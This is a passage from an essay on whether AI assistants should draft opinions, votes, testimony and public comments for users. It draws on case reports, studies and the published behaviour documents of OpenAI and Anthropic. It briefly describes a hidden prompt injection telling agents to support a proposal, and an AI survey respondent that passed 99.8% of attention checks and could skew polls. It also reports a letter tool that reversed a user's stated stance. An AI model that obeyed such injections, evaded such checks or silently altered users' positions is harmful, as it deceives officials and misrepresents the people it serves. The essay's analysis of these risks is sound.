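The most common objection to asking first is that it takes time, since the resident has to answer questions before getting a letter. But checking a draft also takes time, so the difference is smaller than it looks. In the autocomplete study, people took about 31% of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone, because they had to read and judge the suggestions. A chat assistant that writes the whole letter surely saves more time than that, especially if the resident barely reads the draft.

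Asking first saves time on average when (1 − *p*) × *w* is greater than *q*, where *p* is the chance that the assistant guesses the user's stance correctly, *w* is the time the user loses on a wrong draft, and *q* is the time it takes to answer a question. If a wrong draft wastes 40 seconds and a question takes 10, an assistant with an even chance of being right should ask, because guessing wastes 20 seconds on average. If it is 95% sure, guessing wastes only two seconds on average, so it should write the draft without asking. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the harm done when a user sends a wrong draft without correcting it, which is another reason to ask.

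Some people will also find questions patronizing, and Kant's views lend them support. He disliked the "guardians" who supervise other people's thinking at least as much as he disliked the laziness that lets them do it. He wrote that enlightenment requires only freedom, so an assistant that withheld the letter until the resident had reflected enough would be a new kind of guardian. This is an argument against insisting on an answer, but not against asking. A secretary would ask "Which side are you on?" before writing the letter, and few people would take offence. But an adult who wants a letter written may reasonably resent being asked "Have you considered how cyclists feel?", which is more like a teacher's question.

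People also differ in how much they like being questioned. *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) tested a Socratic chatbot and a narrative one with instructors. Those who were optimistic about AI tended to prefer the Socratic version, and more cautious instructors the narrative one. The evidence for this split is weak, because at least one of the differences behind it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But if the split is real, people who are wary of AI may also be less willing to answer its questions.

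### Questions that steer

The most serious objection is that questions influence people too. If the assistant had opened with "Are you worried about losing the bus?", it would have put the bus into the letter as surely as a draft could. Bhat and colleagues found that even rejected suggestions affected what people wrote, because some writers went on to argue against them. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who talked to the neutral chatbot tended to change their opinions after that conversation, while the others tended to change theirs after the group discussion. Good reflection may have exactly this effect, but it means nobody should assume that neutral questions leave opinions unchanged.

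In the Main Street example, the risk is mostly in the third step, where the assistant brought up crossing the road. The resident had not mentioned it before, and it ended up in the letter. The assistant could instead ask, "What would a neighbour who supports the closure say?", as the chatbot in the experiment did, and let the resident supply the other side. Or it could skip the step, which seems best whenever the user already has a stance and a reason and hasn't asked for help deciding. Open questions about the user's own situation steer the user much less, because the assistant does not have to name a topic. Some influence will remain, but it is easier for the resident to ignore a question about deliveries than to notice that a fluent paragraph about deliveries has replaced their own concern.

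### How many questions to ask

Many requests need no question about the user's opinion because the user has already given it, perhaps earlier in the conversation. *Think Before You Accept* (2026), an experiment on whether having to justify accepting an AI suggestion makes people more critical of it, began with 129 drafts of student proposals. The students reported using AI on 59 of them, in 39 cases to improve the writing and in only eight to generate some or all of the essay. For most of those students, being asked their opinion would have been a nuisance. It would also be a nuisance to a user who wants a practice speech, a sample letter to rewrite, or a comment on a hotel breakfast they have already called good.

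One question is usually enough when the user has given only a topic and wants to be done quickly. The assistant can ask, "Are you for or against it, and what's the main reason?" and write a short letter from the answer. If the user has given a stance but no reasons, the assistant only needs to ask for the main reason. For a user who finds typing difficult, it could offer two or three short answers to choose from, along with "none of these".

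A longer exchange makes sense when the user says they are unsure, or when the task is meant to make them think, as with the nursing student's page about a hospital placement. The user should be able to end it at any point by saying "just write it", and the assistant can then write from what it has and leave gaps for the rest. If the resident answers the first question with "I don't mind, you pick", there is no opinion yet to write up, and the assistant can offer to explain the plan before anyone drafts a letter.

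## The case for leaving votes, testimony and public comments to the person

Some people think an assistant should leave the content of a few kinds of statement entirely to the user, even if the user would happily sign whatever it wrote. Votes and witness statements are the clearest examples, and survey answers, public comments, graded reflections and apologies are similar in some ways. On this view, these statements are valuable only because a particular person made the judgement they contain.

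It doesn't matter who drafts a tenancy agreement if the text is good, but a vote has to come from the voter. If an assistant correctly guessed how everyone in a town would vote and filled in all the ballots, the totals would be right, but the town would not have held an election because no residents would have voted.

This position still allows an assistant to explain a ballot measure, find the deadline for comments, or correct the spelling in an apology. It only rules out letting the assistant decide how the person votes or what the comment or apology says.

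### What the recipient relies on

A court listens to a witness because the witness was there. If a witness to a car crash says the traffic light was red, the statement is evidence only if the witness would have been less likely to say so had the light been green. The likelihood ratio, *P*(statement | red) / *P*(statement | green), measures the strength of that evidence. If a careful witness says "red" 90% of the time when the light is red and 10% of the time when it is green, the ratio is 9, and a judge who began with even odds should move to 9 to 1. An assistant that knows only that there was a crash might write "the light was red" because stories about crashes often include a red light. It would be just as likely to write this if the light had been green, so the ratio is 1 and the judge learns nothing from the statement, even if it is true.

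Pollsters also need each answer to be the respondent's own, because they use the answers of a few people to learn about many. In a poll of 1,000 people in a country with 50 million adults, each respondent represents 50,000. "Don't know" is a useful answer too, because it shows that people haven't made up their minds. An assistant that replaces it with a fluent opinion removes that information.

An assistant's guesses make poll answers less varied and may all lean the same way, whereas individual respondents' mistakes partly cancel out. If true support is *s* and a share *a* of respondents leave a yes-or-no question to an assistant that always answers yes, the poll will show support of (1 − *a*) × *s* + *a*. With true support at 48% and 5% of respondents using the assistant, the poll shows 50.6%, and interviewing more people would not correct the error.

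A vote is a choice, so it can't be inaccurate in the way that testimony can. Election officials rely only on an eligible person having decided each vote, even if that person followed a party leaflet or tossed a coin. If an assistant decides instead, the result partly reflects the assistant's leanings. A resident can correct a letter to the city by sending another, but because ballots are secret, nobody can find and correct one once it is in the box.

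The case is weaker for public comments. Much of a good comment is argument, and officials can check an argument without knowing who wrote it. If an assistant notices that the traffic study for a proposed closure of Main Street left out Saturdays, the city should want to know, whoever points it out. The city can't as easily check how the closure would affect the people who wrote in, or how many of them mind, so it depends on residents for that.

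A teacher who reads the nursing student's page on a hospital placement wants to see what the student understood and what to work on next. If the assistant supplied the insights, the teacher may skip a lesson the student needs. The grade may also mislead a later employer about what the student can do.

Someone who receives an apology wants to know that the other person understands what they did wrong. An assistant told only to "write an apology to my friend" has to guess the offence, and a graceful apology for missing a dinner is worse than none if the friend is upset about something else. But endorsing an assistant's draft can do more for an apology than for testimony, because the draft may show the user for the first time why a remark hurt. If they then send it, they have the understanding their friend hoped for.

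### Help with wording

The position depends on separating help with wording from the choice of content, which is usually easy.

| Statement | Help that leaves the judgement to the person | Help that replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Explaining a ballot measure in plain words | Picking the candidate or the side |
| Witness statement | Putting events in order, correcting grammar | Adding a detail, or more certainty than the witness has |
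| Survey answer | Translating the question | Choosing the answer, or filling in a "don't know" |
| Public comment | Turning the resident's notes into a letter | Choosing the side, inventing an experience |
| Graded reflection | Correcting the language, if the teacher allows it | Supplying the insight |
| Apology | Making a clumsy sentence kinder | Deciding what the person is sorry for |

Testimony is the hardest case because small edits can change what the witness claims. Changing "I think it was red" to "It was red" improves the sentence but strengthens the claim, and changing "going fast" to "speeding" adds a claim about the speed limit. So an assistant that helps a witness should keep the hedges and plain words, even where they read badly. Apologies have a similar problem. "I'm sorry I offended you" is kinder than "I'm sorry you were offended", but it also admits fault, which the user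 may not have intended.

Even explaining a survey question can affect the answer. If respondents ask what "traffic calming" means, more of them will probably say they support it if the assistant says "making streets safer" than if it says "speed bumps and narrower lanes".

### Forged letters and loaded forms

Officials have recently had good reason to doubt that comments come from the people named on them. But most known cases involve someone deceiving the public, and few involve an assistant doing what its user asked.

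The Bay Area Air District, which regulates air pollution around San Francisco, has a rule that will phase out gas water heaters in homes. Its board members received emails, apparently from residents, calling for more study of the social and economic effects of its rules. A watchdog group obtained 85 of these emails. According to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026), a software company that uses AI sent them, paid by a business group called the Bay Area Council.

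In the San Francisco Chronicle's *‘This was forged’*, residents denied sending such emails, and the newspaper confirmed that at least ten had gone out without the named person's consent. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) quotes Anthony Clewis, whose name was on one of the ten, as saying, "I never wrote the letter." The Sierra Club campaigns for the rules, so it is a party to the dispute. The ten denials do not show whether the other 75 emails were genuine. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* dates the emails to 2025 and leaves open whether AI wrote them.

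In November 2026 the board delayed the water-heater requirement by a year, to January 2028, and exempted low-income owners, according to Bay Area Air District's *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026). Board members had themselves raised questions about cost in May, so it isn't clear that the emails made any difference.

Checking comments after they arrive is difficult. Southern California's air regulator received more than 20,000 comments against similar rules before its board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. Takemura reports that staff then contacted 172 of the people named on the comments. Only five replied, and three of those knew nothing about their letters. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his agency had written. The company that delivered the comments denies using AI for them.

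The UK government had a similar problem on a larger scale in 2023, when it consulted the public on youth vaping. The health department identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses (76%) as coming from bots, according to a study by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore described in the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). While 81.3% of all the responses appeared to oppose restrictions on disposable vapes, 79.6% of those the department accepted as valid supported them. The department excluded the suspect responses from its decision, and the restrictions became law.

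Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) explains that the suspect responses had only multiple-choice answers and no written text, so they shouldn't be treated as a case of AI writing people's opinions. The study doesn't identify the technology behind them. The Guardian called them AI bots, but a simple script could have ticked the boxes. The department also withheld the data the researchers needed to check its classification.

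Whoever sent the vape responses and the ten disputed emails submitted statements that the supposed senders had not made. A rule about what chat assistants should write at a user's request would not have stopped them.

In August 2026, Rachel Antell, who finds archive footage for documentaries, visited a campaign site that offered to help people write to California's attorney general, who was suing to block Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. She typed a sentence thanking him for trying to block the merger. Antell (2026) recounts in *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* that the site produced a draft in her name urging him to "drop your opposition" to the merger. The draft also included a memory of "a time when finding consistent work felt impossible", which she had never mentioned, although the founder of the company behind the software says it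 helps people tell their "real" stories.

Antell could read the message before sending it, so she caught the reversal. The site's operator seems to have chosen the stance before she typed anything. Even someone who thinks an assistant should write whatever the user asks would object to that, because Antell had asked for the opposite.

Philip Morris, the tobacco company, offered a tool that asked users a few questions and then wrote a first-person response for them to submit to a European Union consultation on tobacco rules. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) summarises a Dutch journalistic investigation of the tool. Users could choose from eleven "important aspects", but only one favoured stricter rules. In at least 50 cases, the tool added arguments against regulation that the user hadn't selected. The investigators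 analysed more than 65,000 responses and judged that 22,500 were AI-generated, almost all with this tool.

Many of the smokers who used the tool presumably did oppose stricter rules, so the responses may have stated their position correctly but given the company's reasons for it. This resembles the risk with the Main Street letter more than forgery does, because these users wanted the text and submitted it themselves. But the company had an interest in the outcome and named itself only in small print.

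### Recommending a vote and predicting one

The day before the US midterm elections, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates.

A recommendation, like a newspaper's endorsement, leaves the choice to the voter. But when the voter has said nothing about their priorities, it is hard to know what an assistant's recommendation is based on. Bot Mutiny cites a study in which researchers forced models to pick candidates in the midterms. The Grok model picked the Republican 92% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time. OpenAI objects that the test, which used its interface for developers, doesn't reflect how ChatGPT behaves. A forced choice is also poor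 evidence of what a model would tell someone who had explained their priorities. But a voter who types only "just tell me who to vote for" may get an answer that depends mostly on which app they use.

Voting advice sites such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat ask for the user's position on a list of policies and then show how closely each party agrees. A chat assistant could do the same and also explain why a party holds a position. The voter would still have to decide whether they trust the party that best matches their views to govern.

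Some researchers want to go further and have software predict the vote itself. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) explored a system in which each citizen has a personal software agent that represents their preferences and could vote on their behalf. They argue that elections make people choose between whole programmes. A Brazilian who liked one candidate's plans for pharmacies and the other's plans for industry could vote for only one candidate. Few people have time to vote on every policy separately, but an agent could do it for them.

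The researchers used data from 267 volunteers who, during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, had chosen between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes. They trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and on details such as their age, sex, education, location and political leaning. They then used the models to predict the other half's choices from those details. The best model was right 76.7% of the time and three others around 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. In most comparisons, the models also did better than assuming that everyone prefers the proposals of the candidate on their own side.

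These figures are for choices between two proposals, such as clean energy and subsidised medicines, so they don't show how well a model would predict a vote in a referendum. If its errors were independent, an agent that is right 76.7% of the time would match its owner on all of ten questions only about 7% of the time (0.767¹⁰). The models predicted liberal and college-educated volunteers better than others, and some models often changed their answer when the researchers swapped the order of the proposals. Gudiño and colleagues say that language models are not ready for such a system.

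Current models would probably do better than these, which date from 2024 or earlier, and an agent could learn from its owner's past choices as well as their age and schooling. Gudiño-Rosero argues in the introduction to a 2026 thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, that an agent must represent a citizen's preferences accurately enough before it can extend that citizen's participation. Such accuracy is surely necessary, but it may not be enough.

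A woman who has been married for forty years may know exactly how her husband will vote, but nobody would let her fill in his ballot for him. Even if she were right every time, she would be predicting a choice he hasn't made yet, and he could change his mind on the way to the polling station. A government's claim to authority also rests on people having chosen it, so even a perfectly accurate opinion poll could not replace an election.

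Supporters of the idea can reply that a citizen who sets up an agent, looks at how it plans to vote and can overrule it has made a choice. This seems right if the citizen does look, and the prediction is then only a draft for them to consider. But the agent is supposed to save people from considering dozens of proposals, and the more useful it is for that, the less likely they are to check what it does.

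Predictions are easier to defend as estimates of public opinion. In a study by Gudiño and colleagues, answers from 5% of the volunteers accounted for about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were in the whole group. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%. A city could use such an estimate to decide which questions to put to residents, as long as it didn't report the predictions as residents' answers.

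### Surveys answered by AI

Even a model that predicts people's opinions needs real people's answers to learn from, and it is becoming harder to be sure that survey answers come from people. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that took on a made-up person's background and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of the standard attention checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. The paper also shows that someone could instruct it to push a poll's results in a chosen direction.

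This is impersonation again, since no person with those opinions exists. But online panels often pay people to take surveys, and a real panel member could let an assistant answer for them. The pollster would then have a real name, age and address attached to opinions the assistant made up. The panel member may see no harm in this, because a survey about supermarkets is dull and nobody will ask them to defend their answers. It is better for a respondent who doesn't want to think about the questions to leave them blank or drop out, because pollsters can count the people who do.

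### Proxies, form letters and other tools

Democracies already let people vote with help or through someone else. In the United States, a voter who can't see or read the ballot can choose almost anyone to help, but not their employer or an officer of their union. In Britain, a voter who will be away can appoint a proxy. A reader could fairly ask why an assistant should not do the same jobs.

An AI assistant probably should be allowed to read out the names on a ballot and mark the one a blind voter chooses. The voter still makes the choice, and software that did this reliably would give many people more privacy than they have now. Proxy voting is a harder case, because voters normally tell their proxy how to vote but can't check afterwards. They can choose someone they trust, though, and British law lets nobody act as proxy for more than four people. This limits the damage one bad proxy can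 do, whereas one AI model could vote for millions. American law also bars voters' employers and union officers from helping them vote, which suggests a worry about helpers who have power over the voter or a stake in the result. It is reasonable to ask whether the company behind an assistant has either.

The second objection is that form letters are legal and nobody thinks their senders composed them, so an assistant should be as free as a campaign group to write the whole text of a comment. But officials can recognise identical letters and treat them as a petition. In an earlier UK consultation, on plain packaging for tobacco, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns, according to the study that Bot Mutiny describes. Officials could see this and weigh those responses accordingly, which would have been much harder if each one had used different words and given a different reason.

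Campaigners know that individual letters carry more weight than form letters. Government Technology reports that the company behind the Southern California comments advertises AI help with writing custom letters in place of repetitive ones. Earthjustice, an environmental group on the other side of the Bay Area dispute, tells supporters in *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules* that officials look closely at messages in people's own words, and then suggests things to write. The suggestions are harmless if supporters pick the ones that are true of them. A hundred letters with different invented experiences would be worse than a hundred copies of one honest form letter, because officials would mistake them for independent evidence. If a resident wants to support a campaign but has nothing to add, an assistant could therefore offer a short, plain letter that simply states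 their support.

The third objection is a practical one, that if a careful assistant refuses to write the comment, the user can open another chatbot, or a site like the one that reversed Antell's message, and may end up with something worse. This is a good argument against flat refusals, because a resident who is told "I can't help with public comments" loses an assistant that might have explained the plan and kept invented experiences out of the letter. It is a weaker argument against asking "Which side are you on?", since most people would find it quicker to answer than to switch to another product. It also doesn't give an assistant a reason to invent testimony. A lawyer would decline to write a false witness statement even for a client who may well get one elsewhere.

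A fairly modest version of the position withstands the objections. An assistant should not make up what a witness saw, decide how someone votes, or answer a survey as if it were the respondent. It can write most of a public comment or apology once the person has supplied the judgement.

### When the assistant can also submit the text

When a chat assistant returns a draft, the user still has to copy it, open the right form and send it. These steps are a nuisance, but they give the user a reason to look at the text. Antell found out what the site had done because the message was waiting in her email account for her to send. An agent that could submit the message itself might have told her only that it had written to the attorney general.

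Agents can also comment on things the user has never heard of. Planning Magazine describes an AI service in the UK that lets a person register an objection to housing projects and then automatically sends it to every project under review. Someone may oppose building on green fields but have no objection to flats on an old car park nearby. The service would send the objection anyway, and the planner would reasonably assume that the person had looked at the plans.

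An agent that reads documents before acting is exposed to whatever other people have put in them. Part of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis tests prompt injection, which is text written to change how a model behaves, on models that combine many people's opinions into a statement of consensus. Someone could likewise hide an instruction in a proposal's text telling any agent that comments or votes to support it. A resident who read the page would ignore the instruction or never see it, but their agent might follow it.

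Lawmakers may also have to decide whose act a submission is. A California bill, SB 1159, would clarify that AI systems and automated agents are not "persons" under the state's transparency and governance laws, according to the Sierra Club. The bill targets software that floods agencies with fake comments. It would be strange to read it as excluding a resident who approved a letter and had an agent deliver it, since the post office does not become the author of the letters it delivers. It is less clear whether a comment is the resident's own if the resident gave a general instruction six months ago and never saw the text.

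The simplest safeguard is for the agent to show the user the final text and recipient of each statement, and to wait for approval before sending it. A resident could still tell it to watch for any plan that moves the number 14 bus stop and draft an objection when one appears, but they would then have to read the draft and decide whether that particular plan bothers them. For a vote, the agent should leave the ballot blank until the voter has named a choice, because someone who opens a completed ballot may simply approve it.

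## What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

Companies that build assistants have to choose between these positions or leave the choice to the model. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document on how their models should behave, Claude's Constitution and the Model Spec respectively, and train their models on it. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both admit that their models don't always behave as described, so their documents are better evidence of what the companies want than of what a user will get.

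The constitution's passages on honesty and epistemic autonomy include no example of a user who wants an opinion to send as their own. Press summaries of the newest Model Spec don't mention such an example either. Both documents contain principles that are relevant to the Main Street request, but applying them takes some inference.

### Anthropic's constitution

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. The essay example strongly suggests that when a resident pastes in a full draft of a letter, Claude should fix the sentences and leave the argument alone. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing a user's code, but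 not necessarily fix them. Similarly, if the resident's letter objects to losing a bus stop that the plan actually keeps, Claude might point out the mistake and let the resident decide what to do about the paragraph.

The resident who gives only a topic is a harder case. Anthropic tells Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request, avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. "Write my opinion" seems ambiguous, since a letter for the closure and a letter against it would both fit. But Anthropic also lists unnecessary clarifying questions among Claude's possible faults, along with needless refusals and caveats. The item about questions concerns only "simple agentic tasks", in which Claude carries out a job for the user. Still, a reader of the whole list would expect Claude to ask the resident one short question rather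 than several.

A passage about harm also supports asking the resident which side to take. Askell and Carlsmith hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own judgement than for what a user explicitly requests. They compare a financial adviser who puts a client's money into bad investments unprompted with one who does so on the client's instructions, and think the first is more to blame. The resident requested a letter but didn't specify a side, so by this reasoning Claude would be more responsible for a letter against the closure if it had chosen that side itself. One misjudged letter does little harm, though, so the passage supports asking more than refusing.

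The harm rules also cover writing that could mislead other people. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to produce deceptive "artifacts", such as essays. An invented story about a delivery van nearly hitting the resident's daughter would presumably count as deceptive, since the official would take it as fact.

The constitution is fairly permissive about helping a resident who has chosen a side. Claude can write a persuasive essay it doesn't agree with, and it may add a caveat saying so. The resident would have little use for the caveat, because they didn't ask what Claude thinks of the closure. Claude should also make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, so a supporter and an opponent of the closure should get equally good letters.

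### Reliance that a person would endorse

Under the constitution, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse doing so on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. The situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. This exception probably covers the nursing student who has to write a reflection, but probably not a shopkeeper whose consultation response is due at midnight.

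But the shopkeeper might be glad, after long thought, that Claude writes their letters and still disagree with the opinion in this one. So the test can justify Claude in drafting the letter, but Claude can't use it to decide which side to take.

Askell and Carlsmith also worry that, because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They want Claude to favour approaches that help people reason well and don't lead to "a homogenization of views". This gives Claude a reason to ask for the resident's stance even if the resident would be happy with whatever it wrote, because many such letters could all lean the same way. Claude has to judge how much inconvenience to one resident this justifies, and Anthropic warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

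### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that more capable models have to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". Under the new version's five core values, GPT (the spec's name for the model) should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support human agency, and take care in its work. Faithfulness is the foundation, and OpenAI describes it as understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves".

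The value of human agency seems to be a reason for the assistant to ask which side the resident is on, because picking a side for them does not support their ability to choose. It is also a reason to draft the letter once the assistant knows their side, because a resident who writes badly can act more effectively with a good letter.

In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) had three general principles: maximize users' freedom and the help they get, minimize harm, and choose sensible defaults. It called the assistant "fundamentally a tool". It also told the model to consider which of its actions depended on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. In an earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said it wanted models to help users make their own best decisions without steering them. The idea of asking the resident which side they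 are on therefore predates OpenAI's current version.

The 2026 version adds guidance on memory and other context, human agency and social norms, and drops most of the rules about style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He regrets that the new version drops sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which he doesn't consider matters of style.

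OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule, but users can explicitly override many defaults, and context alone can override a "guideline". For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI tells GPT to approach questions objectively by default. A user can explicitly ask it to take a side, but it shouldn't take one just because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

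A user who says "Write a letter against the closure" is clearly asking the model to take a side, while a user who says "Write my opinion" is asking for a one-sided letter without naming the side. OpenAI probably wrote its rule to prevent flattery in the model's own answers and may not have had letters in mind. But it would be odd if GPT could infer which side a user is on but not that they want a one-sided answer.

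### Predicting what the user would say

The most relevant passage in the new Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes, is about users who might regret what they have asked for, such as someone who wants to send an angry email. GPT can mention the possible regret and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI is concerned that a model that "privately decides" what people want would undermine their agency.

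In the email example, the user has asked for one thing and might come to prefer another. The resident hasn't asked for either side, so the passage doesn't directly cover predicted opinions. Extending it to them seems reasonable, because a model that guesses an opinion the user hasn't stated is also substituting its judgement for the user's.

How serious this is depends on what the assistant does with its guess. If the draft begins "I've assumed you're against the closure", the resident can see that the opinion is a guess and easily correct it. Without that line, the resident has to notice the guess for themselves. An agent that submits the letter before the resident has seen it treats its prediction as the resident's decision. The voting agents that Gudiño and colleagues explored would do the same if they voted without their owners' approval, even if their predictions were far more accurate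 than 76.7%.

Assistants with memory will make such predictions more often. Suppose the resident complained to ChatGPT twice last spring about parking on Main Street, and in another conversation asked about their mother's arthritis. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the new Spec's section on using this kind of information. Under that section, GPT should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and should not turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would have serious consequences, it should state its assumption or ask.

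The resident complained about parking but didn't say they opposed the closure, and they may have stopped driving there since. GPT could ask, "You mentioned trouble parking on Main Street. Are you against the closure?" This is quick to answer, but it brings up parking before the resident has said what bothers them. Leaving out the complaint would steer them less, and GPT could still use it later if they brought up parking themselves.

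Mentioning the mother's arthritis also raises a privacy problem. According to Cornelißen, the Spec requires GPT to consider whether information suits the audience. For example, if a user has told GPT that she is pregnant, it must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. Cities often publish consultation responses, so the resident may not want their mother's diagnosis in the letter, even though it is true and would make the letter more persuasive. An assistant with memory is more likely to disclose a reason that the user would have kept private, although it is less likely to invent one.

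Users can also ask GPT how it used what it remembers, and it should answer fully and accurately. That would help a resident who wondered why their letter was about parking, but only if they thought to ask before sending it.

### Easy examples and hard cases

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its examples have "overdetermined answers". Every consideration in them favors the same answer, so they don't show the model or the reader what OpenAI wants when considerations conflict. The pregnancy example seems to fit this description, since hardly anyone would disagree with its answer. The same seems true of an example that Cornelißen reports, in which an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed.

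The parking complaint is a harder case. Suppose four in five people who complain about parking on the street oppose the closure. With the same invented figures as before (40 seconds lost to a wrong draft, 10 to a question), guessing wastes eight seconds on average, so if only time mattered, the assistant would write the letter without asking. Faithfulness to a user in a hurry also favours guessing, while human agency and the warning about predictions favour asking. An example like this one would show how OpenAI wants GPT to balance its values, and whether a line stating the assumption would be enough.

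Easy examples have some use because they show what a principle is about, and no document could cover every request. But OpenAI explained in the 2025 version that it spells out defaults partly because a model that works everything out from high-level principles is less predictable, which is a good reason to include some hard examples too.

The constitution is open to a similar objection. Its essay example is easy, and Askell and Carlsmith say little about how to tell genuine ambiguity from the ordinary vagueness of a short request. They generally prefer good judgement to strict rules and accept that this makes Claude less predictable. They also worry that training on a narrow rule can have broad effects. They suggest that training a model always to recommend professional help when people discuss emotions might teach it that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking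 to. Training Claude always to ask before writing an opinion might have a similar effect.

### Three requests under both documents

The table applies both documents to the resident's request in three forms. All the entries are inferences.

| What the resident types | What the constitution implies for Claude | What the Model Spec implies for GPT |
|---|---|---|
| "Write my opinion on closing Main Street" | Ask which side they are on, because the request is ambiguous | Ask, or write a draft that states which side it assumed |
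| "I'm against it. Write the letter." | Argue that side well, without a lecture or invented experiences | Argue that side, using memories only if they suit a public letter |
| A full draft, with "improve the flow" | Edit the sentences, keep the argument, mention any mistakes | Edit as asked, even if past chats suggest a different view |

The documents agree more than their different styles would suggest. The main uncertainty in the second row is how to handle reasons the user didn't give. A resident who types only "I'm against it" presumably expects the letter to include reasons, and the most plausible reading of the request is that the assistant should suggest some. OpenAI's distinction between what a user said and what the model inferred would favour marking those reasons as suggestions, as would Anthropic's concern for people's own reasoning. But a user could reasonably find the marks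 fussy in a four-sentence letter.

The Spec's rule on memory applies to the third row. According to Cornelißen, a preference that GPT infers from context can never override a user's explicit instruction. If the resident praised car-free streets a year ago and now pastes in a letter against the closure, GPT should edit the letter they wrote. As with the angry email, it could mention that they may find the tone too harsh tomorrow, then leave it alone if they like it.

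The companies differ more over how far the model should weigh society's interests for itself. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. Because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom", OpenAI wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the effects on public debate as part of its own judgement.

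Suppose the resident answers the question about sides with "I don't care, you pick." GPT then has an explicit instruction, and the chain of command seems to let it choose unless a higher rule forbids it. OpenAI has committed not to let its models be used for "eroding participation in civic processes", but it probably had organised campaigns in mind. Claude has more reason to hesitate, because it would have to consider what happens if it picks for thousands of people. Either model could suggest a letter that truthfully says the resident has no preference.

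### When a campaign gives the instructions

Users often reach these models through other companies' products. A campaign group could build a letter-writing tool on Claude or GPT and instruct it to write only letters against the closure. Both companies seem to allow this. OpenAI ranks developers' instructions above users', and Anthropic generally lets businesses change Claude's even-handed defaults on political topics.

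If a resident who supports the closure used the tool, it could tell them that it only writes letters opposing it. But both documents appear to prohibit the tool from quietly reversing the resident's position, as the merger site did to Rachel Antell. Anthropic forbids businesses from making Claude use deceptive tactics that could harm users, and OpenAI has ruled out using its models for manipulation.

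A tool that keeps the user's position but adds the campaign's preferred reasons is harder to judge. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose them to competitors. That may work for an office product sold by monthly subscription, but it is less reassuring for a free campaign tool that most people use once, particularly if they never learn that the campaign supplied the reasons in their letter.

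## Does the text say what the user thinks?

An assistant can misstate an opinion even after the user has stated it. Suppose the resident says they are "mostly against" closing Main Street, and the assistant writes a letter that opposes the plan without reservation. Even if the letter contains only the resident's own reasons, the official who reads it will probably think the resident feels more strongly than they do. Röttger and colleagues measured such errors on a large scale by comparing readers' impressions of the same people from their own writing and from AI-assisted writing.

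### The experiment on political opinions

The researchers recruited 1,501 UK adults, representative of the census on age, gender and race, and gave each three political propositions drawn at random from a pool of 100. One proposed compulsory Covid-19 vaccination for everyone eligible. Each writer rated their agreement, listed their reasons in bullet points and wrote a paragraph. One of three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT) then wrote a paragraph based on one of these inputs. The writer had to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and say which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

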